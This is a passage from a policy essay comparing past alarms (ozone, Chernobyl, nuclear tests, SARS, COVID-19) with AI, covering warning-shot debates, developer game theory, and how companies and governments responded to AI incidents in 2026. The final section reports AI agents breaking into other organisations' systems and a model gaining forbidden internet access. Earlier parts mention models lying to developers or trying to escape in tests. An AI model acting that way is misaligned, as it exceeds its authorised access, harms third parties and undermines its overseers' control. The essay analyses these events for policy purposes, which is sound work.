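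Benedick, who took part in the negotiations, gives a similar account. Because the treaty made it certain that the CFC market would shrink, research into alternatives became profitable. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. AT&T helped develop a citrus-based cleaning agent for circuit boards. Each fall in costs made the next round of cuts easier to accept. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) calls this approach of successive cuts "start and strengthen".

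It is hard to say how much of the surge in research was due to the treaty, because the proof against CFCs came only six months after the signing, and companies might have expected strict national rules even without an international agreement. The American government already believed in 1987 that the first cuts would be cheap. Most likely, low expected costs made a modest treaty possible, and the treaty then lowered the cost of a complete phase-out. This leaves more hope for climate change than Sunstein's figures do, because an agreement that starts with affordable steps may make the expensive ones cheaper.

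### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. One requires a country to warn others quickly of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and provide help.

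They could work this fast partly because the IAEA already had non-binding guidelines on both subjects. Governments had agreed on nothing stronger after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, which released far less radiation than Chernobyl. The Chernobyl accident seems to have persuaded them to make the guidelines binding.

The new duties were also easy to meet. Countries have almost nothing to do unless they have an accident, and they cannot hide a large one for long, as the Soviet Union had just found out. Neither convention required anyone to make a reactor safer. Governments adopted a treaty on reactor safety only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, without penalties. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on safety improvements, including upgrades to older plants. The United States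 and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

### Nuclear treaties after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The following August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. They disagreed about underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow agreed in less than two weeks on a treaty that left out underground tests. Each side could detect the other kinds of test from a distance.

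The history of the partial nuclear test ban is some of the best evidence that an alarm can change an outcome. The Soviet Union rejected a partial ban proposed by the United States and Britain in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, but agreed to a similar one in 1963. However, Soviet relations with China were also breaking down in 1963, which gave Moscow another reason to improve relations with Washington, and people in many countries had been protesting against radioactive fallout for years.

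The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

The link between the crisis and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is weaker. The UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in 1961, and China's first nuclear test in 1964 was a more recent cause for worry. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty served the interests of both the United States and the Soviet Union, which wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.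 India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### SARS and the health regulations of 2005

The respiratory disease SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002. China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003, and the virus spread to more than two dozen countries. About 8,100 people fell ill and 774 died before health authorities contained it that July.

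In 1995, WHO's members asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The work moved slowly until the SARS outbreak. In May 2005, less than two years after the outbreak ended, governments adopted rules covering any event that could become an international health emergency. A country must assess such an event within 48 hours and report it within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO may also act on information from other sources and ask the government to confirm it.

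The regulations also required every country to build up its ability to detect and contain outbreaks by 2012. This was the expensive part, but the regulations created no dedicated fund to pay for it and no penalty for failing to do it. By late 2014, only about a third of countries said they had done it.

The regulations had been in force for more than 12 years when COVID-19 appeared. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by the health authorities in Wuhan and asked China about it the next day. China replied on 3 January, missing the 24-hour deadline for a first answer. WHO declared an emergency under the regulations later that month. The regulations also required governments that restricted travel beyond WHO's advice to explain why within 48 hours, and many didn't. The agreement reached after an earlier alarm thus helped WHO raise the alarm about COVID-19, but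 it could not make governments cooperate afterwards.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares these cases with climate change and the sharing of COVID-19 vaccines. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Decisive actors | Cost of acting | Benefit from acting alone | Checking compliance | Penalties for outsiders | Clarity of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | A few producing countries | Low | High for the United States | Fairly easy | Trade limits | Disputed until 1988 |
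| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Countries with reactors | Very low | Small | Easy for large accidents | None | Unmistakable |
| Test ban, 1963 | Three | Low, with underground tests allowed | Small | Easy from a distance | None | Clear |
| Non-proliferation, 1968 | Two superpowers and the countries able to build a bomb | Low for nuclear powers, higher for others | Varies with a country's rivals | Possible with inspections | Limits on nuclear supplies | Clear |
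| Health regulations, 2005 | Nearly every country | Low for reporting, high for preparing | Moderate for preparing | Hard | None | Clear |
| Climate change | A handful of large emitters | High, but falling | Small for costly cuts | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Very few | Clear to governments |
| COVID-19 vaccine sharing | Rich buyers and producing countries | High during the shortage | None or negative | Fairly easy | None | Unmistakable |

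The clarity of a danger does not explain well which alarms led to agreements. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about the ozone hole, yet they hoarded vaccines during an obvious pandemic. The number of actors needed for a solution explains little more, since a handful of countries could also solve most of the climate problem. The cost of acting fits the pattern best. It also matters whether a country benefits from acting alone, but governments can agree without that benefit when a duty is as easy as reporting an accident.

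The comparison suggests only that alarms speed up agreement when acting requires little sacrifice or is in each party's own interest. None of these alarms quickly led to an agreement in which the main actors made large sacrifices mostly for others' benefit.

### How little so few cases can prove

Adding successes does not remove the original selection problem. Climate change and COVID-19 are in the table because cooperation failed, and the other cases are there because an agreement followed, so nobody can use this sample to estimate how often alarms lead to agreements. That would require a list of alarms chosen without regard to their outcomes, including the many that people have since forgotten.

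Seven cases compared on six characteristics can also fit many explanations. Sunstein warns that his own comparison has only two data points. Anyone who fills in such a table already knows the outcomes and may call a duty cheap to meet because governments accepted it, which would make the conclusion true by definition.

Comparisons within a single case are somewhat better evidence, because the alarm and most of the governments are the same. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on warnings within five months but took eight years to adopt general duties on reactor safety. In 1963, they banned the nuclear tests they could easily give up and kept the others. After SARS, they accepted duties to report outbreaks and to prepare for them, but most missed the deadline for preparation, which was more expensive. Cost may not be the only reason for these differences, since safety rules are also harder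 to draft than a duty to warn other governments.

A wider search might find a clear counterexample, which would weaken the conclusion considerably. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a candidate. Just over three years after the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap or cancel dozens of battleships, which were among their most expensive weapons. But the treaty also spared them a naval arms race that none of them wanted to pay for.

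## What the two cases do and do not show about AI

The alarms that led quickly to agreements mostly required only small concessions. Restraining AI would require some of the world's richest companies to give up large profits, so countries might cooperate as weakly after an AI alarm as they did after COVID-19. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued this in 2022, and his critics' replies show how far the comparison holds.

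### Soares's argument

In early 2021, Soares advised people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, to work on pandemic policy as practice for AI. He told them that if governments would not ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic had killed millions, they would not coordinate on AI either. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, judged that the practice run had failed. His argument has five parts:

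1. COVID-19 was a warning shot about engineered pandemics. This does not require the virus to have come from a laboratory, because the pandemic showed how much harm any new pathogen can do.
2. A ban on the riskiest research should have been easy. Governments often pay for the work, and only a few researchers want to do it.
3. People tried hard to get a ban or something better, and achieved almost nothing.
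4. AI is a harder case, because a huge industry gains from pressing ahead and the reasons to expect a catastrophe are more abstract.
5. An AI warning shot would therefore probably not lead governments to act adequately either.

The third part is weaker than it was in 2022 because the United States has since barred federal funding for some of these experiments, but there is still no global ban.

Soares himself considered two objections. The first is that AI may need only small or imprecise government measures, a view he said he did not really understand. The second is that governments may listen mainly to senior advisers, and the people who worry about AI will be more senior in twenty years. He had some sympathy with the second, but thought anyone relying on it must explain why sensible advice should carry so much more weight in 2041 than in 2021.

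His conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that a government which fails at an easy task will fail at a harder one.

### Replies to Soares

Readers who replied online disputed that premise. One pointed out that government competence varies widely between subjects, so a government can mishandle an easy problem and still handle a harder one well. This reader called COVID-19 a single example and suggested that there was still perhaps a 10% chance of sensible government action on AI.

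Others looked for harder problems that governments had handled. One reader suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons, which should have been harder to restrict than gain-of-function research because many countries had strong reasons to want a bomb, while hardly anyone gains from the research. If that is right, the unstated premise is false. But the superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and could put pressure on them. Chemical weapons had proved of little use between major armies by the time governments banned them. Another reader recalled a researcher's summary that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. The major powers do want AI, so these successes are weak evidence about whether they would restrain it.

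A simple calculation shows how much one failure should count. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that governments handle 60% of clear warnings adequately and that they handle only 10%. The observer would put the chance of an adequate response to the next warning at 35%. After one failure, that chance falls to about 25%, which is a real change but leaves another failure far from certain. Soares's test has an advantage over most historical examples because, by his account, he chose it before he knew the result.

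Part of the disagreement is about how good a response has to be. A colleague who defended the essay explained that Soares considers AI a much harder problem than any that governments have managed before, so even matching their best past performance would not be enough. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well anyway will think governments need to do much less. Even a badly drafted rule could give safety researchers useful time if it delayed dangerous training by a year.

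One forecaster roughly estimated the chance that warning shots would lead people to prevent an AI catastrophe, assuming that one would happen without them. The estimates were a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they could get the plan carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan would then prevent the catastrophe. Together these give less than 1%. The first three alone give 13%, so the rest of the drop comes from doubt that even a good plan would work. The response to COVID-19 is weak evidence about whether such a plan would work, because that depends largely on how hard it is to make AI safe.

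Several readers objected that Soares had looked only at governments. They argued that a frightening event might persuade AI companies to adopt better safety methods or slow down, and might lead more researchers to work on the problem. Soares would accept part of this, since a colleague said Soares puts more hope in companies than in governments. But competing companies face the same difficulty in coordinating as countries that agree on a danger.

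*We might get lucky with AGI warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more optimistic about governments. It argues that political sentiment could change very quickly if a powerful AI system terrified American and Chinese officials. Much of the world went into lockdown within two weeks in March 2020, which supports this argument. However, governments failed to share vaccines the following year for reasons other than sentiment.

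### The later version by Yudkowsky and Soares

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Its online supplement includes *Will there be warning shots?*, which repeats the argument about gain-of-function research. They write that even a remote chance that such research had caused the pandemic should have been enough to ban it. They add that the subject has become more politicised, so the world may be less able to deal with it now than before COVID-19.

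Yudkowsky and Soares also give reasons for pessimism that do not depend on the pandemic. They doubt that the warnings will be clear, because an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet. Some systems have already lied to their developers or tried to escape in laboratory tests, and most people were unconcerned. They expect each later attempt to seem familiar and unremarkable until one succeeds.

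They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a survivable disaster. In their view, a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that serves as a warning will come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to design a deadly virus, for example, AI companies might reply that the real danger was misuse and that the world now needed better AI to defend itself.

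*Preparing for a warning shot* disputes the older assumption that no meaningful warning would come before a catastrophe. One reason it gives is that AI systems have uneven abilities, so a system could be skilled enough to attempt something alarming and still make a mistake that exposes it. The exposed attempt would at least warn people about the right danger, though companies might call it a fault they could fix.

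Fixing a fault in an AI system may be the difficult part of responding to it. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, engineers traced the probable causes and changed the design. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot do the same, because they train systems whose workings they do not understand in detail. When a system misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. COVID-19 was easier in this respect, because scientists could start designing vaccines as soon as they had the virus's genome.

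Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence research. Their precedent is the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which included overthrowing the government of Iraq, though it had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Supporters of a ban would therefore need allies in government before the disaster. People who want to build military AI faster would also need such allies, and could use the same disaster just as effectively.

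### Why people may not agree that they have seen a warning

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, not something they observe directly. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore promising only to worry once something convinces them.

Gwern's main example is Sydney, the name that Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in early 2023. Sydney threatened some users, and many people found this funny because the chatbot could not carry out its threats. A Microsoft executive treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Gwern expects early attempts by AI systems to deceive people or gain power to look similarly incompetent.

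Near misses can also reassure people. One person hears how close the Cold War came to a nuclear exchange and concludes that the world was lucky, while another concludes that the system worked. When people take a risk repeatedly and nothing bad happens, they come to treat it as normal. Gwern notes that many industrial accidents develop this way.

The objection is weaker for real disasters, because Gwern counts only events in which nothing bad happened. COVID-19 killed millions, and few people could dismiss that for long. People could still disagree about what it was a warning of, as they did over gain-of-function research.

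Better evidence can sometimes settle such a disagreement, as it did once scientists traced the ozone hole to CFCs. Sceptics of AI risk could say in advance which event would change their minds and what they would then support. This would not bind them, but it would make the event harder to dismiss.

### What an event needs before people act on it

A group of researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI has proposed conditions that an event must meet to lead to effective action:

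- It has to be likely enough to be worth planning for.
- It has to come while people can still prevent the larger catastrophe.
- People have to feel its effects strongly.
- It has to happen suddenly, so that they don't get used to it.
- It has to surprise them enough to make them reconsider their beliefs.
- They have to see that AI caused it.
- It has to turn them against further AI development, instead of persuading them that they need more AI.
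- Somebody has to have a workable policy ready.

Climate change gives no sudden warning, since each record summer is only slightly hotter than the last. COVID-19 was sudden and affected almost everyone, but it was not a clear warning about laboratories because its origin remains unsettled. A pandemic that someone designed with AI might not be a clear warning about AI either, since investigators might never find out how its maker had worked. People might also respond by wanting more AI to develop treatments.

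A cyberattack on essential services might work better as a warning about AI, because investigators can sometimes identify an AI system's involvement from the speed of its work or from its instructions in a company's records. Past attacks suggest that the public and political reaction depends more on disruption to daily life than on technical sophistication. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression except on security specialists. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline in the United States damaged no equipment, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. Even after a worse attack, people might mainly demand AI systems that could defend against the next one.

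The conditions are useful for judging whether people will recognise a danger, but they leave out whether the main actors gain by cooperating. After Hiroshima, the danger was sudden and obvious, and its cause was clear. The United States also had a policy ready, and in 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it and built its own bomb by 1949.

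### AI compared with the two hazards

Several features of AI affect whether a joint response would be in each party's interest. The table compares AI on these features with climate change and with the parts of the COVID-19 response where the features matter most. The last column gives a rough judgement of whether AI is easier or harder to coordinate on.

| Feature | Climate change | COVID-19 | AI | For AI, coordination is |
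|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive actors | A handful of large emitters | A few vaccine producers and buyers, but every country for containment | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China | Easier |
| Supply of a key input | Fossil fuels in many countries | Vaccine factories in a limited number of countries | Advanced chips from very few suppliers | Easier for now |
| Speed | Decades | Weeks | Possibly months | Harder than for climate |
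| Checking compliance | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Easy for exports, hard for laboratories | Easier for large data centres than for what runs on them | Mixed |
| Profits from continuing | High | Very low for gain-of-function research | High and growing | Harder |
| Knowing where the danger begins | Wide range of estimates | Clear once the virus was spreading | No agreed estimate | Harder |

#### Actors and chips

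Few companies can build the most advanced AI systems, so an agreement would need to bind only a few parties. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). Coal and oil executives would be very unlikely to sign a similar statement about fuel.

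The small number of companies also makes it harder for governments to judge the danger for themselves. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, concluded that a handful of companies had most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the American government was trying to catch up. Officials who depend on a company for information are in a weak position to order it to stop.

Governments can use the chip supply to enforce limits on AI, but they have no similar way to enforce limits on fossil fuels. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips used to train AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but mainly to stay ahead of China, which responded by investing in its own chip industry. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips,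 so control over the supply will probably become less useful.

#### Speed and checking

The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems then improve much faster, even a treaty negotiated as quickly as the one on tobacco control could come too late. Governments moved faster after Chernobyl, but they already had guidelines to build on. The speed of AI progress does give executives and politicians a more personal reason to act than they have on climate change, because those who would make sacrifices for restraint could expect to be alive when the catastrophe would otherwise happen.

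Large data centres are relatively easy to detect because they use as much electricity as a town and are hard to hide from satellites. It is much harder to find out whether one is training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. The statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* admits that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow development across the whole industry. An alarm could bring in money for such tools, but they would still take time to develop.

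#### Profits

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that AI companies have warned of danger for years while their business has become enormously lucrative. It also quotes a New York state legislator on technology companies' long history of promising one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. This commercial interest supports Soares, because even a few virologists with no comparable business to defend lost the argument over gain-of-function research only slowly.

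However, an AI company that stopped training more powerful models could keep selling the ones it had, whereas a coal company that stops mining has nothing left to sell. A pause would therefore cost an AI company much less than closing, as long as its rivals also paused and could not attract its customers with something better.

#### Knowing where the danger begins

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could escape control. Suppose the danger begins with one of the next ten generations of models, each equally likely. The first generation carries a 10% risk, even though building all ten would make the catastrophe certain. If nothing happens, the risk for the second rises to one in nine, or about 11%. But the developers may feel safer after the first success, as one would expect from Gwern's account of near misses. If the danger were equally likely to begin with any of the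 next 50 generations, the risk for the first would be only 2%.

AI safety also resembles containing an outbreak more than cutting emissions, because one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Each developer's participation may therefore be essential, which weakens the incentive to free-ride.

### One developer's choice

Suppose a developer gains 4 by continuing to build more capable models and would itself lose 100 in a catastrophe. Each percentage point of risk adds 1 to its expected loss, so it should stop only if stopping lowers the risk by more than 4 percentage points.

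| Situation | Risk if it continues | Risk if it stops | Value of the risk removed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It alone creates the risk | 10% | 0% | 10 | Stop |
| Rivals continue whatever it does | 10% | 9% | 1 | Continue |
| It alone creates the risk, which it believes is small | 2% | 0% | 2 | Continue |

A frightening event could change the last case. If it convinced the developer that the risk was 10%, the developer would stop without any agreement. But some people may be hard to convince. In a forecasting project that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at about 0.1%. They expected to raise this to only about 0.25% after a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or caused billions of dollars in damage. This small increase does not prove that they would ignore such disasters, because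 they may have assumed that the world would respond strongly to them.

The alarm gives a developer much less reason to stop when rivals continue. If it convinced everyone that the total risk was 30%, and one developer still accounted for a tenth of it, that developer would remove only 3 percentage points by stopping. Stopping alone would be worthwhile only if the developer put the total risk above 40%. Some developers also argue that they are more careful than their rivals, so stopping alone would make a catastrophe more likely. A developer who believes this has no safety reason to stop alone, however large the risk.

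All the developers would benefit from stopping together, because each would give up a gain of 4 to avoid an expected loss of 10. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI leaders that a slowdown may be needed but no company can afford to slow down alone. Their situation may not be the prisoner's dilemma named in the headline, because a developer might prefer to stop once all the others have. If continuing alone still creates a 10% risk, for example, the developer gains 4 but expects to lose 10.

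That makes it an assurance game, in which an alarm can help by changing what developers expect of each other. Compared with everyone stopping, a developer that continues loses 6 whatever its rivals do, while one that stops loses 9 if they continue and nothing if they stop. A developer should therefore stop if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that all its rivals will.

The result depends on how much a company would gain by continuing after all the others had stopped. Having no active competitors might raise that gain from 4 to 15, and the company would then prefer to continue. The game would again be a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies would need inspections and penalties as well as an alarm. Governments might see a similar gain in military superiority.

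A government also has a reason to act that a company lacks, because it is responsible for everyone the catastrophe would harm. If it valued the loss at 1,000 instead of 100, removing even 1 percentage point of risk would be worth 10, and it should stop its own developer even if foreign rivals continued. This changes if the government also expects much larger gains from AI than the company does.

### How far the comparison with COVID-19 holds

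If governments responded to alarm about AI as they did to COVID-19, they would probably introduce drastic measures at home within weeks. They might soon agree on undemanding duties, such as reporting serious incidents to one another. They would struggle over who must give up computing power and who gets access to the most useful systems, much as they have over pathogens and vaccines. They might also compete for chips and defensive AI, as they did for masks and vaccine doses in 2020, and so speed up the development that had alarmed them.

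However, strong domestic measures could achieve more against AI than they did against the virus. A lockdown in one country did not stop the pandemic from spreading in others. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States could stop much of the most advanced work with domestic law, and an agreement with China could cover most of the rest. Neither step would need the consent of nearly 200 governments. Governments also accepted enormous economic losses in 2020 when they felt threatened, which suggests they might give up the profits from AI if they felt threatened by it.

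But most governments closed their countries only once the virus was spreading among their own people. They acted to limit a current disaster, while an AI alarm would have to lead them to prevent a future one. Soares's example is closer to AI in that respect, because a ban on gain-of-function research would also have been a precaution. Its main weakness is that people still dispute whether such research had anything to do with the pandemic, so an AI disaster with a proven cause would be a fairer test of governments.

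Climate change fits AI less well because emissions come from almost every part of the economy, and any country can add to them. It is still a useful warning about uncertainty, because governments have known the general danger for decades without agreeing on how much restraint is enough. The same could happen with AI if an alarm showed that advanced systems were dangerous but not which ones.

The comparison fails most seriously if the first unmistakable sign of danger from AI is also the catastrophe. Governments were still there after COVID-19 to debate how to handle the next pandemic, but they would not survive an AI disaster on the scale that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

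## How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI systems got into other organisations' computers without permission, and the companies that built them slowed down for a while. These incidents are a small and partial test of how people respond to a warning about AI, since they did limited damage and many of the responses are unfinished.

### The incidents

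The incidents involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. About 700 agents took part, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

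The AI incidents of 2026 did little damage compared with climate change or COVID-19. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no incident disclosed by early November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

### Pauses by single companies

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety work. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. About three weeks later, its research model reached the internet, and OpenAI paused again.

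The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither evaluator had checked the repairs.

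In late September OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a model a few weeks before its release probably costs more than an 11-day pause, since customers may go elsewhere.

Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay of at least six weeks, which moved the main training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls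 six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to continue. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. The article concedes that this is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

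Anthropic has also promised that for the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which research counts as safety research.

Sceptics also point out that the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic launched new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists launches by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within two days in early October. Some of these launches were cheaper models or new interfaces, which a company can release without making its most powerful systems more capable. Such launches are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they seem, but they show that the companies gave up little current income.

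The pauses are better evidence of self-interest than of cooperation. A company whose agents break into other firms risks lawsuits and lost customers, and protecting a model from theft keeps it out of rivals' hands. Like the developer in the earlier example that creates the risk by itself, these companies gain from stopping whatever others do. The harder case is a company that has fixed its own faults but stays paused because the whole industry is moving too fast.

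### Appeals to slow down together

AI company employees had already called for ways to slow the whole industry in their July statement, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies admit outside evaluators and give them the same kind of access as employees.
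2. Industry and democratic governments work together to control the pace of AI development.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours.

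Four days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs revealed that the company had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) named competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to going further.

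Competition law is another obstacle, one that governments negotiating over emissions or vaccines do not face. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly may be acting as a cartel. Amodei acknowledged this and said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued over an alleged agreement of this kind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

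*AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that the companies repeated their appeals on 30 November but asked for different things. Amodei wanted Congress to require independent audits and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

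These proposals are compatible, but they would cost different companies different amounts, so choosing between them is part of dividing the costs, the fourth step from danger to joint action. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules and small ones can't. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill partly addresses this objection. According to Baker Botts, it would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But some safety advocates worry about small models too, since anyone can download and alter them.

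Others, including some employees, think the companies are asking for too little. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even its best safety practices are inadequate. Axios reported in November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

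### The American government

In mid-September, senators were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents made binding government standards necessary. The coalition opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a bill before the November elections.

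On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee this, have an outsider assess it, and report the results to independent board members. The Center for AI Safety thinks these promises add little to what the leading companies had already offered. It thinks the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards may be more important, because this might work as the waiver from competition law that Amodei wanted.

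President Trump said he would do nothing to "stifle" AI and called claims about its risks a "hoax". But the accord he published treats those risks as real and acknowledges that its steps might later become law.

Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form their internal teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the January date. With these dates set, outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have kept at least the simplest promises.

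The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These results are ambiguous evidence that voters feared AI escaping control, since people also object to data centres because of electricity prices and water use.

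Leading House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party group of House members that plans to investigate the causes of incidents and advise Congress on its response. Democrats are also reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. But the president can veto any bill, and most need 60 of 100 Senate votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

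### Rules that were already on the way

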